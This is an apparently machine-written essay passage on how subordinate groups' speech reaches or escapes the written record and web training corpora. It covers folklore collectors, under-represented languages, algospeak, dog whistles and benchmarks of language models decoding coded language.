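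Collectors also decided what was fit to print. In Joel Chandler Harris's books, characters are seldom whipped. Fortier, despite his nostalgia, printed a story in which a character's enemies rub him with turpentine and red pepper, a punishment that real slaves had suffered. Jones printed one in which a newly arrived African, hoeing cotton in the sun, notices that his master is sitting with his feet crossed. So a collector's opinions did not always keep criticism out, particularly if he failed to recognise it.

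Some voices are missing from folklore collections because of who did the collecting. *African-American Folktales*, a teaching guide, notes that two stories Hurston collected are about rivalry between men and women rather than slaves and masters, and asks whether it matters that she was one of the few female collectors. Alice Mabel Bacon, a white teacher at the Hampton Institute in Virginia, started a folklore society there in 1893 because she thought white people could not do the collecting. Its mostly Black members published their findings until 1900. Later scholars made relatively little use of these findings, and some complained that the collectors' motives were unknown. Joel Chandler Harris's motives were known, because he wrote about the old plantation with open longing.

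Joel Chandler Harris also invented the narrator, Uncle Remus, a devoted old servant who tells the stories to a white boy. Remus says "fokes" for "folks". The two spellings sound the same, so the odd one only makes Remus look ignorant. The boy speaks standard English, although a Georgia planter's son would have had an accent too. He corrects Remus for mispronouncing "Mexicans". In 1900 about 45 per cent of non-white Americans could not read, against 6 per cent of whites, so the joke was mostly for white readers. Later editors who standardised the spelling removed the insult, but also much of the remaining evidence of how the tellers talked.

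Even in this form, Remus withholds things from the boy. Documenting the American South, an online library, recounts that he stops the tar story while the rabbit is still stuck, and the boy learns about the briar patch only when he asks again days later.

### Folklore as data

In their 2021 paper "Folklore", the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue tried to measure values from folklore. They used a catalogue by the Russian scholar Yuri Berezkin that lists which motifs, or story elements, appear in the oral traditions of about 1,000 societies. One such motif is a trickster who pretends to be dead. They first checked that the motifs matched known facts about each society, such as its geography. Then they used software and human readers to classify the motifs by theme, and compared the results with ethnographic records and modern surveys.

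Societies whose stories showed men as dominant and women as submissive tended to give women a lower position, both historically and today. Where stories more often punished the trickster, people today were more trusting and more prosperous. The patterns also appeared among the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same institutions but whose parents came from different places, so present-day laws or incomes are less likely to explain them all.

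The catalogue describes whole societies, so it cannot separate the stories the poor told one another from those everyone told. This matters most for trickster tales. Michalopoulos and Xue treat tales in which the trickster is punished as a sign that people do not tolerate antisocial behaviour. But a slave who told a story in which Brer Rabbit got away with theft may have trusted his neighbours and thought that stealing from the master was fair. The results also depend on collectors. If a collector left out punishments, as Joel Chandler Harris often did, the people whose stories he recorded would appear more tolerant of cheating than they were. Neighbouring societies also borrow stories from each other, so a thousand traditions provide fewer than a thousand independent tests.

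For subordinate groups, comparing stories that different collectors obtained from the same people would be more informative. Researchers could use the Hampton society's reports and the white collectors' books for a count like the one Escott made of the interviews with former slaves.

### Languages the web barely contains

Many people have no written version of their stories. In 2021 Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, included 7,139 living ones. It had evidence of a developed writing system for 4,065 and listed the other 3,074 as probably unwritten. Even where a writing system exists, people may hardly use it.

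Languages that many people write can also be scarce online. Aeon's 2025 essay *Holes in the web* gives figures for Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The last column divides each language's share of the pages by its speakers' share of the world's population, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Language | Speakers, share of world population | Share of Common Crawl | Ratio |
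|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 20% | 44% | 2.2 |
| Hindi | about 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| Tamil | about 1% | 0.04% | 0.04 |

English has about eighty times as much text per speaker as Hindi. Tamil has slightly more text per speaker than Hindi, although Aeon calls its situation worse. Part of the gap between English and Hindi exists because Indians often write online in English, or type Hindi in Latin letters, which language-identification software can miss.

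Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little presence online, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large online presence. CC-100, a collection of web text that Facebook researchers assembled around 2020, contained about 505 million words and word fragments of Icelandic and 24 million of Javanese. That is nearly 1,600 for each Icelandic speaker and about one for every three Javanese speakers.

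Khanna and Li classify about 2,000 languages as effectively invisible online. These languages score above the median for vitality, which combines the number of speakers with how securely people pass the language on, and below the median for online presence. Many are small, and Khanna and Li are wrong to describe them all as having millions of speakers, because only about 400 languages have even one million. The Javanese example does not depend on this mistake.

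A group can hold political power even when its language is scarce in the written record. Most of Indonesia's presidents have been Javanese, yet Javanese speakers learn to read mainly in Indonesian, the national language, and use it for much of their writing. Icelanders, by contrast, use Icelandic in school and with government.

Scripts make the counting harder still, because some writing exists in a form that language models handle badly. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) found that 60 of 158 living scripts lacked complete digital support, and could find no usable Wikipedia paragraphs in the traditional Javanese script. A Javanese Wikipedia does exist, but people now usually write the language in Latin letters. Two Guinean teenagers invented another script, Adlam, for the Fulani language in the 1980s. Language models split its letters into such small pieces that a Fulani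 text in Adlam takes roughly twenty times as many units as an English one with the same meaning.

### Registers missing from well-recorded languages

A language can have millions of pages online that don't show how poor people talk to each other. Khanna and Li give the example of Hindi, where "correct" usually means formal and written. That leaves out regional varieties and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that millions of people use every day.

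The distinction is unusually clear in Javanese, which has different vocabularies for different relationships. "To eat" is *mangan* among friends, but a speaker uses *dhahar* when the person eating is someone he must honour. A corpus could contain a great deal of Javanese but very little of the speech level that servants use among themselves, or the reverse, and counting pages by language would not show which.

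Almost any text in a language helps a model if that language is missing from its training data, but adding more newspapers and government pages makes the imbalance worse when only the private register is missing. A missing register is also harder to notice, because a model may write fluent formal Hindi with no obvious sign to the user that its training data includes little of how labourers in Lucknow complain.

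### Whether oral languages need text technology

The linguist Steven Bird, who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, thinks that developers misunderstand small oral languages. Developers rank all languages from "low-resource" to "high-resource" and assume that every language should move up the scale, acquiring first a corpus and then translation software, speech recognition and chatbots. In a 2022 paper, Bird argued that local languages, contact languages and standardised languages serve different purposes. People who speak a small local language usually also speak a more widely used one, in which they can read, write and deal with officials. They use the local language mainly with people they know, who understand them without software. Two years earlier, he had warned that treating Indigenous languages as data that anyone may take undermines the people with authority over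 the knowledge in them.

If Bird is right about this division of labour, someone who writes to officials in the national language and grumbles at home in the local one will leave mostly the first kind of speech online. The language barrier then hides the grumbling without anybody having to use a code. This would not apply everywhere. In Sedaka, rich and poor spoke the same language, and the poor still had a nickname for Kadir.

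Several large projects have meanwhile proceeded on the view that more languages should have the technology:

- African Next Voices, with money from the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages by 2025, much of it about farming, health and education.
- Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages. Meta published it with transcribed recordings in about 350 of them, for which it paid local speakers.
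- Google and its African partners released WAXAL in early 2026, with about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in more than twenty languages. Many of the speakers were describing pictures.

The case for these projects is strongest for people who speak only a local language or cannot read. They are often older and poorer, and they include women with little schooling, so Bird's assumption that speakers also know a second language fails where help would matter most. A farmer who can ask about crop disease by telephone does not need to read. Bird's argument also has little force against recording Hausa or Yoruba, which have tens of millions of speakers and their own newspapers. It applies more directly to the smallest languages in Meta's collection. For those languages, the main question is whether the speakers want the software, since some communities would rather have no recordings at all.

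### Talking to a recorder

Recorded speech is not necessarily offstage talk, because people may speak differently when observed. Labov's observer's paradox is that linguists want to know how people speak when nobody is observing them, but can find out only by observing. The picture descriptions and farming questions in these projects also avoid most sensitive subjects, so a model could learn from them how a Kikuyu farmer pronounces "fertiliser" without learning her opinion of the man who sells it.

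Recordings can still capture a private register if people are recorded in the right company. In Alim's study of how teenagers spoke to Stanford students, the teenagers sounded quite different among their own friends, although they were being recorded then too. The presence of a recorder may therefore matter less than who else is there. But people can relax their grammar and still be careful about what they say about a landlord.

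The effect of such recordings on the written record depends on that caution. Suppose a project visits the invented village, whose written record contains 67 remarks about the landlord, 17 per cent of them critical, and adds 100 more. If the tenants are as guarded with the recorder as with the landlord, criticism falls to about 13 per cent of the enlarged record. If they talk as they do among themselves, the same number of hours of recording raises it to about 55 per cent. The lower figure is more likely if anyone can download the recordings, because the landlord could then listen to them.

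## Coded language in public text

A tenant who suspects that the landlord may hear a recording can avoid complaining, or can complain in words the landlord won't follow. Such disguised speech often gets written down, as folktales were, but a historian or a language model must recognise the complaint as code and work out what it meant to learn anything from it.

### Polari and the grass mud horse

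Polari was a vocabulary that many gay men in Britain used in the mid-twentieth century, when sex between men was a crime. It drew on the slang of sailors, actors and fairground people. Two friends on a bus could say "Vada the bona omi", meaning "look at the nice man", without most other passengers understanding. From 1965 the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne* featured two camp characters, Julian and Sandy, who spoke Polari to an audience of millions. In 1967 Parliament partly decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales. Polari soon went out of fashion, probably because gay men had less need of a code and many other people had learned some of it from the programme.

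Chinese satire often relies on words that sound alike. In 2009 Chinese internet users invented an animal called the grass mud horse, whose name, *cao ni ma*, sounds much like an obscene remark about somebody's mother. In songs and cartoons it fought the river crab, *hexie*, which sounds like "harmony", the government's word for the social order it claimed to protect by censoring the web. A filter that looked for the banned characters would miss the puns, but Chinese readers understood them, and presumably the censors did too. Unlike Polari, which kept eavesdroppers from understanding, the grass mud horse was mostly a way to mock the censors.

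### TikTok creators and the words they avoid

Algospeak is the use of altered spellings and substitute words to avoid automated moderation, real or supposed. On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". They also wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", which TikTok's text-to-speech feature read aloud as "le dollar bean", and lesbian users adopted the phrase as a name for themselves.

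For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023), Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 creators who made videos about subjects such as sex education, books and gay life. Most had been notified that they had broken the rules, and several believed in "shadowbanning", in which a platform hides a video without telling its maker. The creators considered the affected videos harmless. One, who taught people about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment".

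Three of the 19 interviewees suspected that some creators blamed shadowbanning when a video was simply unpopular, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". The researchers found their interviewees by searching TikTok for algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common the fear of shadowbanning is. Sixteen of the 19 were white, so the study is also weak evidence of who fears it most.

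Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, studied coded words and found that creators most often disguised words about race, gender and sexuality. Calhoun discussed the research in an interview with Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. People of all backgrounds disguised their words, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators.

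TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether these groups run a greater risk, but their fear has some basis. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites leaked documents showing that the platform's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people, among others.

Some people use coded words without being afraid. Creators have called white people "blank google doc" and "8.5x11", the size in inches of a sheet of American printer paper. Calhoun and Fawcett found that the habit had spread to videos at little risk of censorship, where people used it to be funny, make a social comment or show which side they were on. A count of coded words meant to measure fear would therefore include some used as jokes.

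A text corpus also misses some coded meanings. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) describes TikTok users combining writing, sound and images to disguise what they mean, and a transcript would omit visual cues such as facial expressions.

### Film recaps and the advertising law

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, looked for algospeak in 200,913 Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot. The recaps came from 96 YouTube channels. Of these, 73 also operated on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, where they were usually much more popular. Software read the on-screen captions, the language model GPT-4o picked out words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, and Zhao checked its suggestions by hand. This produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao did not look for emojis or substitute words, so the counts are minimums.

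About 80 per cent of the channels altered words, but only 15 per cent of the videos contained an altered word. Even the words in the dictionary usually appeared in their normal form. Zhao's counts add up to about 90,000 altered uses out of 3.3 million, or 2.7 per cent. The table shows seven of the fifteen topics.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses of these words |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
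| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| The state | 1,599 | 1.8% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |

Creators of film recaps altered words about killing in their captions, presumably because the subject is sensitive, but they also altered "most" and "first". They probably did so because China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce this strictly against merchants. However, a film recap isn't an advertisement, and a vice-president of Douyin has said that the platform's restrictions apply only to e-commerce.

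The 498 videos in which creators had inserted an advertisement support this explanation. In these videos, where the law might apply, creators altered superlatives such as "most" in 3.0 per cent of uses, compared with 2.2 per cent in other videos that the same channels posted on the same days. They altered words about the police less often in the videos with advertisements, in 1.3 per cent of uses compared with 3.3 per cent, and Zhao could not explain why.

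Zhao also ran a sample of the captions, with the normal words restored, through two commercial programs that creators use to check for risky words before posting. One program most often flagged uncivil and violent language, and the other most often flagged words that might break the advertising law or had led to penalties before. This is weaker evidence of what creators were worried about, because together the programs caught only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample, and they flagged words that creators had left alone thousands of times.

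An altered word shows that the writer thought the normal one was risky, or copied somebody who did. The risk need not be political, or even real. A reader who took every altered word for dissent would misread the 10,000 cases in these captions that involve words like "most" and "first".

The dictionary contained hardly any disguised references to China's leader, Xi Jinping, or to gay and transgender people. Zhao suspects that creators avoided these subjects altogether because the penalties were too severe. If so, people use code for moderately risky subjects and say nothing about the most dangerous ones. But film recaps seldom have a reason to mention Xi, so his absence is weak evidence.

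The captions also show how hard it can be to identify the audience a writer feared. Many creators apparently wrote them with Douyin in mind and then posted the same videos on YouTube, where a reader might attribute the odd spellings to YouTube's rules.

### When the powerful use code

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but has a second, often hostile, meaning for insiders. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, most of them American. To most people "cosmopolitan" means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish". If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant only the ordinary sense, as the French arsonists could when they offered to light a farmer's pipe.

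Scott treated this kind of disguise as a resource of the weak, but powerful people use it too. A politician uses a racist dog whistle to win the support of voters who share the prejudice without losing those who would be disgusted by it, not because he fears a landlord or a master. In Scott's terms, he is expressing part of the dominant group's hidden transcript in public.

Members of white supremacist forums are harder to classify as dominant or subordinate. Moderators on other sites can delete their posts, and many members would say that they are the ones being silenced. But they aim their codes at minorities who often have less power than they do. Coded speech shows that the speaker wants to reach one audience without alerting another, but a reader needs other evidence to know who has power over whom.

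Because a dog whistle also has an innocent meaning, critics can wrongly accuse people who intended only that meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most people who mention bankers or the Federal Reserve have no antisemitic purpose. They searched speeches in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020 for racial dog whistles and found that their use began to rise during the civil rights era and kept rising until the 1990s. This fits historians' accounts of politicians who replaced open racism with hints. However, the search matched phrases without separating coded uses from literal ones, so it counted a senator's use of "welfare reform" whether he was hinting at race or discussing a bill.

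### How well language models decode

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, on the terms in their glossary. It gave the covert meaning 8.5 per cent of the time when asked only what a term meant, and 54.3 per cent of the time when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. Across all prompts, its rate was 56 per cent for phrases from mainstream politics and 29 per cent for phrases from the internet.

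Every term in that test was a dog whistle, so GPT-3 could not mistake an ordinary term for a coded one. A reader of real text has to decide whether a particular use of "cosmopolitan" is coded. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) had language models make this distinction and used the results to build a collection of 16,550 coded examples. The collection is useful for training other models, but they may also learn the mistakes of the models that helped build it.

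Later tests do measure false alarms. They usually report precision, the share of flagged items that really are coded, and recall, the share of coded items that the model finds. A common summary is the F1 score, which is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested seven models on the vocabulary of two forums. One was Incels, a misogynist forum for men who say they cannot find partners, and the other was Stormfront, a white supremacist one. Experts had decided which of 3,050 candidate words from each forum were in-group language. The best model, Llama 3.3, scored an F1 of 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront. Much of the difference arose because members of Incels build words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score for Incels was 71.0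 per cent.

Llama 3.3 defined words much more accurately when the researchers gave it context. For Incels, it got 44.7 per cent right with no context and 90.3 per cent right with full instructions and ten posts that used the word. For Stormfront, it got 73.5 per cent right with ten posts. Stormfront's members use more acronyms and symbols, and posts don't reveal what an acronym stands for if users never spell it out. Context could also mislead the model. On one forum "apache" refers to a joke about transgender people, but all ten posts that the researchers supplied were about actual helicopters.

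The benefit of example posts was less clear when models had to decide whether a word was coded. With the examples, most models found more of the coded words but also labeled more words as coded when they were not, perhaps because they treated the posts' origin as a sign that a word was coded.

These tests all start with a coded term that is already known. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) set the harder task of finding new dog whistles in large collections of social media posts, and found that leading systems failed at it. People rely instead on lists of known dog whistles, which have trouble keeping up with new ones.

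The most recent test concerns restaurant reviews. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, 900 of which contained coded language. The title comes from a reviewer who wrote "Newspaper eat" in English. *Bu hao chi*, "not tasty", sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao* can mean "newspaper". A restaurant owner relying on a translation program would not realise this was a complaint. Some of the 900 reviews hid nothing, because the researchers also counted playful misspellings of words such as "very".

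| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 43% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 68% | 46% |

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so the best current models would probably do better. But precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews, where coded language is rarer. About 12 per cent of the reviews in the test contained coded language, because the researchers had searched for it. When they read 5,391 restaurant reviews without selecting them first, they found 19 coded ones, or 0.35 per cent.

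Judging by its scores, DeepSeek wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the reviews without coded language. At that rate, in 10,000 unselected reviews it would find 28 of the 35 coded ones and wrongly flag about 310 others, so only one flag in twelve would be right. The real proportion of correct flags might be higher, because the researchers had picked some of the uncoded test reviews for looking suspicious.

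A model like this would help a historian, who could read the 340 flagged reviews instead of all 10,000. Its unchecked results would be a bad basis for claims about what reviewers think, and an even worse basis for punishing anyone.

### Why codes expire

A code meant to hide meaning from outsiders stops working once they learn it, and its users then have to replace it or do without. Willie Horton's name is an example. Horton, a Black man serving a murder sentence in Massachusetts, committed a rape while on temporary release. In the 1988 presidential election, a television advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush used the case against his opponent, the state's governor.

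Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked the politics of the members of Congress who mentioned Horton. In 1988 they were very conservative, but critics soon denounced the advertisement as racist, and the members who mentioned him after that were increasingly liberal, presumably because they were condemning the advertisement. The name no longer worked as a dog whistle, though it still appeared in speeches.

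Suppose a group replaces its code every year, outsiders take about a year to work out each code and publish an explanation, and a model's training corpus covers the last ten years. The corpus then contains explanations of the nine expired codes but not of the one in current use, which the group will probably have dropped by the time developers release the model.

None of these studies counted the expired codes in a real corpus. GPT-3's results fit the idea, since it did best on phrases that journalists and scholars had discussed for decades. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised articles exposing them. But mainstream phrases are also more common, which would help a model whether or not anyone had explained them.

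Some codes last much longer. People said "accountant" for "sex worker" before TikTok existed, and many people who write "unalive" don't mind that everyone knows what it means. A code meant to evade a filter can survive publicity as long as its users believe the filter doesn't detect it yet. Other codes become ordinary slang. The invented example therefore fits secret vocabularies best and is least like codes used as jokes or out of habit.

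Expired codes are a serious problem for a moderator who wants to know what a group is saying today, but they matter less to a historian, who needs to know what a phrase meant when somebody wrote it. A model that has learned Polari from later glossaries could help a historian read a letter from 1960, even though nobody has seriously used the code for decades.

A glossary can include only codes that someone has explained. Mendelsohn and colleagues drew theirs from academic work, journalism and websites that track the far right, and most of its entries are racist, antisemitic or transphobic. They note that people who use the codes had little reason to help. Outsiders work to explain the codes of groups that worry them, much as British officials questioned the Santal leaders and not the peasants who stayed at home.

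A nickname that warehouse workers use for their manager is unlikely to appear in any glossary. The results for the two forums suggest that a model could often work out what such a nickname meant from ten messages that used it, if the workers had posted that many where a web crawler could find them.

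## Whether the web records talk among equals

Workers who had a nickname for their manager once used it in the canteen, where nobody wrote it down, but many now type it into a phone. The best reason to think that the web has ended the old imbalance in the written record is that people whose ancestors left little but petitions and rent receipts now write to one another at length. Varun Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, in *Rideshare Transparency* (2025), used a language model to sort more than a million comments from online communities of ride-hailing drivers, a record unlike anything archives hold from the cab drivers of 1850. The drivers wanted to know far more than the apps told them about fares, promotions, routes and who gets which ride.

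The drivers were writing for other drivers, but Uber's managers could also read many such forums. Knowing what people say to one another when their superiors are absent would help us judge how much that matters.

### Barbershops and Bible classes

Harris-Lacewell (2004), in *Barbershops, Bibles, and BET*, studied places where Black Americans believe that only other Black Americans are listening. She drew on Scott but was less interested in resistance than in how people form political opinions while talking about other things. In one of her illustrations, a woman at a Bible class complains about her abusive white supervisor. A man calls the supervisor a godless racist and suggests sabotaging one of her assignments. Another woman thinks this is un-Christian and says God will fight the battle for people who live rightly. Nobody changes sides immediately, but each may shift a little, and a class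 that meets every week may come to favour one answer.

The scene is invented, but the research behind the book included a case study of a Baptist church in Durham, North Carolina, and observation in a barbershop on the South Side of Chicago. *Straight Razors and Social Justice* (Collectors Weekly, 2014) reports that Harris-Lacewell worried a woman's presence would change the barbershop conversation, so Quincy Mills, now a historian, sat there in her place four or five days a week in the summer of 2000. Mills calls barbershops "private spaces in the public sphere". Anyone may walk in, but customers can see who comes in, and they expect what they say to stay there.

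Whether such a place is private depends on who is listening. Before the Civil War, most Black barbers served wealthy white men and turned Black customers away, so a Black-owned barbershop was one of the least likely places for Black men to speak freely.

Harris-Lacewell found plenty of disagreement in these settings. She describes nationalists, feminists, conservatives, integrationists and people who combined several of these outlooks. Her experiments at two colleges indicated that Black conversation encourages some political attitudes and discourages others. Feminist and conservative opinions were often unpopular. A good record of offstage talk would therefore contain arguments about what to do as well as complaints about white people. It would still underrepresent opinions that were awkward to voice in the shop.

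### Enclaves in plain sight

Scholars often call the discussions of a marginalised group a "counterpublic", meaning a rival to the public debate that more powerful people dominate. Squires (2002), in *Rethinking the Black Public Sphere*, thought that one word covered too much. She distinguished three kinds of public by how they behave and what resources they have:

- An enclave hides its ideas and plans from outsiders to avoid punishment. Its members' talk is what Scott called a hidden transcript.
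- A counterpublic argues with outsiders openly, and may also protest.
- A satellite public keeps apart for reasons other than oppression, builds its own institutions, and joins wider debates now and then.

The same person can belong to all three. A churchgoer might plan a boycott with friends, defend it in a newspaper, and spend Sunday in a congregation that would want to be separate anyway.

Counterpublics write for strangers, so they probably leave the most text. That text isn't deferential, but its writers still choose their words with outsiders in mind. An open letter to Congress is therefore a poor guide to what its signatories say at home.

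Blogs complicate the scheme because an enclave can form on a page that anyone can open. *Black Bloggers and Their Varied Publics* (Steele, 2018) examines African American blogs that discussed Black feminism, class and the portrayal of Black people in art and the media. Steele argues that the bloggers drew on Black oral culture to keep their discussions hidden on public pages, and that they chose not to engage with the dominant group. At Data & Society's *Network Book Forum* (2022), she said that "counterpublic" was too simple a name for these blogs, because much of the work there was "intentionally and rather brilliantly hidden" in conversations that depended on shared background.

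It is hard to tell from the posts how much of the hiding was intentional. People writing for friends leave out what their friends already know, as when someone captions a photograph "at the game today!" without saying which game. Black fans of the television series *Game of Thrones* used the Twitter hashtag #DemThrones, which kept their jokes away from most other viewers. In 2014 the broadcaster, HBO, released a hip-hop mixtape to attract a multicultural audience, although it could already have found a large group of Black fans. HBO posed little danger to these fans, who may have wanted privacy from hostile strangers or simply enjoyed each other's company.

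Obscurity of this kind can keep out a person who doesn't know where to look, but not a crawler, which copies a page whether or not anybody understands it. Training corpora therefore probably include a fair amount of enclave talk, but without the background that its readers had. Steele (2022), in *If We Save It—What Will Come?*, describes a long Twitter thread by a Black influencer whom another influencer's fans had harassed for weeks. To someone who hadn't followed the events, the thread might have looked like harmless back and forth. Steele expected somebody studying inventive language to scrape its hashtags anyway.

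### African gig workers

In *Hidden transcripts of the gig economy*, Anwar and Graham (2020) applied Scott's terms to workers on Upwork, a platform where clients post jobs such as transcription and data entry and workers around the world bid for them. They interviewed 65 workers in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda. Clients rate workers, and a bad rating makes the next job harder to get. The platform can also log a worker's hours and take regular screenshots.

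Workers had found ways around most of this. Some bought good reviews from clients who advertised jobs that involved no work. Some shared accounts with relatives, or looked for approved accounts registered in Europe or the United States, because a few clients seemed reluctant to hire Africans. One Kenyan used ten accounts to place more bids. Others added a second monitor, which the screenshots did not capture.

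Upwork's records could therefore mislead a historian much as the tithe office's books in Kedah could. They might show a five-star rating for a job that never existed, a worker listed as American who was really in Nairobi, or a screen of data entry while the worker watched football on another screen.

Anwar and Graham use "hidden" more loosely than Scott did. They apply it partly because workers and clients are seldom in the same place and so cannot confront each other in person. But a virtual assistant in Nairobi twice cancelled his contract with a Canadian client who refused him a raise. The client rehired him both times, although his pay rose by only half a dollar an hour. When a client would not pay a designer in Ghana, the designer removed the remaining files from a shared folder until the client paid. Both men needed the client to notice, so their actions belong to the public transcript.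 These cases show that the public transcript can include defiance from people with something to bargain with. Beginners had less to bargain with, and most of the people interviewed had searched for between a month and a year before they won a contract.

The workers talked among themselves in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, where they swapped advice on bidding, passed on jobs and warned one another about clients who harassed people or paid very little. Anwar and Graham did not name the Facebook groups or quote any posts, because a reader could search for the words and identify the writer. Their article, which is on the web, quotes what workers told the interviewers but not the conversations among workers that best fit its title.

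Some of the groups had well over 10,000 members. Anwar and Graham point out that employers could join a closed group and read what workers wrote there. A barber's customers can see who is listening before they speak, but nobody can vouch for every account in a group that large. Members may be more careful than they would be with friends, or may feel safer than they are.

The interviews also favour educated workers who can be reached online. Of the 65 people interviewed, 54 had at least an undergraduate degree, and the researchers found many of the 65 through social media or the platform itself. A later study of platform workers in Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe, *Trapped in the Matrix*, notes that few empirical studies look beyond Western countries. Much less is known about what African data-entry workers with little schooling say to their friends than about what American drivers post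 on Reddit.

### What a crawler can reach

Most corpora come from pages that a program can open without logging in. The table shows roughly what this means for different settings.

| Setting | Who can follow the talk | Can a web crawler copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barbershop or Bible class | People in the room | No |
| Open blog or forum | Anyone, though outsiders may miss the point | Usually |
| Closed Facebook group | Members, including any employer who joins | No |
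| WhatsApp chat | Participants | Only if somebody posts a copy |
| Paid newsletter | Subscribers | Seldom |
| Company email | Senders, recipients and often the employer | Only after a leak or official release |

People also move from one row to another. In the abstract of *the quiet part outloud*, a University of Oklahoma talk, Steele observes that researchers in many fields have relied on publicly available text, while Black organisers have used group chats, switched platforms, put material behind paywalls or left social media. Steele describes a "disappearing record" of their strategies and thinks the organisers intend some of the disappearance.

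If this is common, the open web may hold more talk among Black organisers from the years when blogs were popular than from the present. People who expect harassment also have more reason to move to private chats than people who post recipes, so the talk that stays in the open may become milder even if nobody's opinions have changed.

### The managers' mailboxes

Powerful people find it harder to keep their private talk out of the record once a court or regulator demands it. The best-known example is the Enron email collection, in which subordinates hedged more than their superiors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put the messages on the web in 2003, while it was investigating the manipulation of electricity prices in the western United States. The version researchers commonly use contains about half a million messages from the mailboxes of some 150 people, mostly senior managers,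 out of about 20,000 employees.

Researchers have studied the Enron emails for two decades because companies rarely let outsiders read their internal messages. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI added the emails to the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, because its other sources lacked email. They made up only about 0.1 per cent of the Pile. Still, the collection included the correspondence of Enron's managers and had no comparable record of what the company's cleaners wrote to one another.

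Only some of this correspondence is a hidden transcript. Much of it is about arranging meetings and lunches, and a junior employee's careful message to a vice-president belongs to the public transcript inside the company. The collection also isn't quite complete, because some employees later had messages removed.

Recordings of telephone calls between Enron's traders are more revealing. A public utility in Washington state that was fighting Enron in court released them in 2004. During California's electricity crisis, Enron had blamed the state's badly designed market. On the tapes, traders joked about the money they had stolen from California's grandmothers, whom they called "Grandma Millie". The tapes are an example of what Scott called the hidden transcript of the dominant, which outsiders rarely hear in the speakers' own voices.

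Such releases over-represent companies accused of wrongdoing. A reader who knew managers only from lawsuits would think them more cynical than they are. Managers have also learned to leave fewer records. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had let employees' chats auto-delete after 24 hours when it should have been preserving evidence for an antitrust case. Executives and Black organisers have both turned to messages that outsiders can't collect, though the organisers had no legal duty to keep theirs.

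### Writers who know they can be seen

When a driver insults Uber on an open forum under a false name, the company can read the insult but can't easily tell who wrote it. In Scott's scheme this is disguised speech, which isn't quite offstage, like the demands of the farm labourers who came at night as Captain Swing. The Black blogs disguise the message instead. Outsiders may be able to identify the author but may miss the meaning. Most of what the open web has added to the record of subordinate groups seems to be disguised speech of these two kinds. The hidden transcript proper is in the group chats, which web crawlers don't collect.

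Disguised speech can still be frank. A false name protects drivers fairly well when they give opinions about pay, and a million of their comments are much better evidence of their grievances than anything they would tell a manager. It protects their methods less well, because the platform may change its software if a worker explains in public how to defeat the screenshots. An open forum is therefore likely to reveal more about what workers resent than about what they do in response. Some tactics are exceptions because they need many participants. Couriers for the delivery company DoorDash openly urged one another to refuse orders that paid less than seven dollars, which would achieve little if only a few did it.

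The other drivers on a forum are an audience too. They reward a good complaint with votes and replies. A driver who is content with the company has less reason to post, and may meet hostility if he does. The comments can therefore show what drivers will applaud, but not how many agree.

A direct test would compare what the same drivers write on an open forum and in a private chat. But the drivers would have to let a researcher into the chat, and they might then write more carefully there too.

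## What language models learn about less powerful groups

When one ride-hailing driver complains to another about a fare cut, the complaint can be lost at any of several steps before it affects a language model.

| Step | What happens | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Somebody types the complaint | Nearly all talk, and the tone and setting of the rest |
| Crawling | A program copies the pages it can open | Private chats and pages that few sites link to |
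| Filtering | Developers discard pages that look obscene, badly written or foreign | Swearing, slang and dialect |
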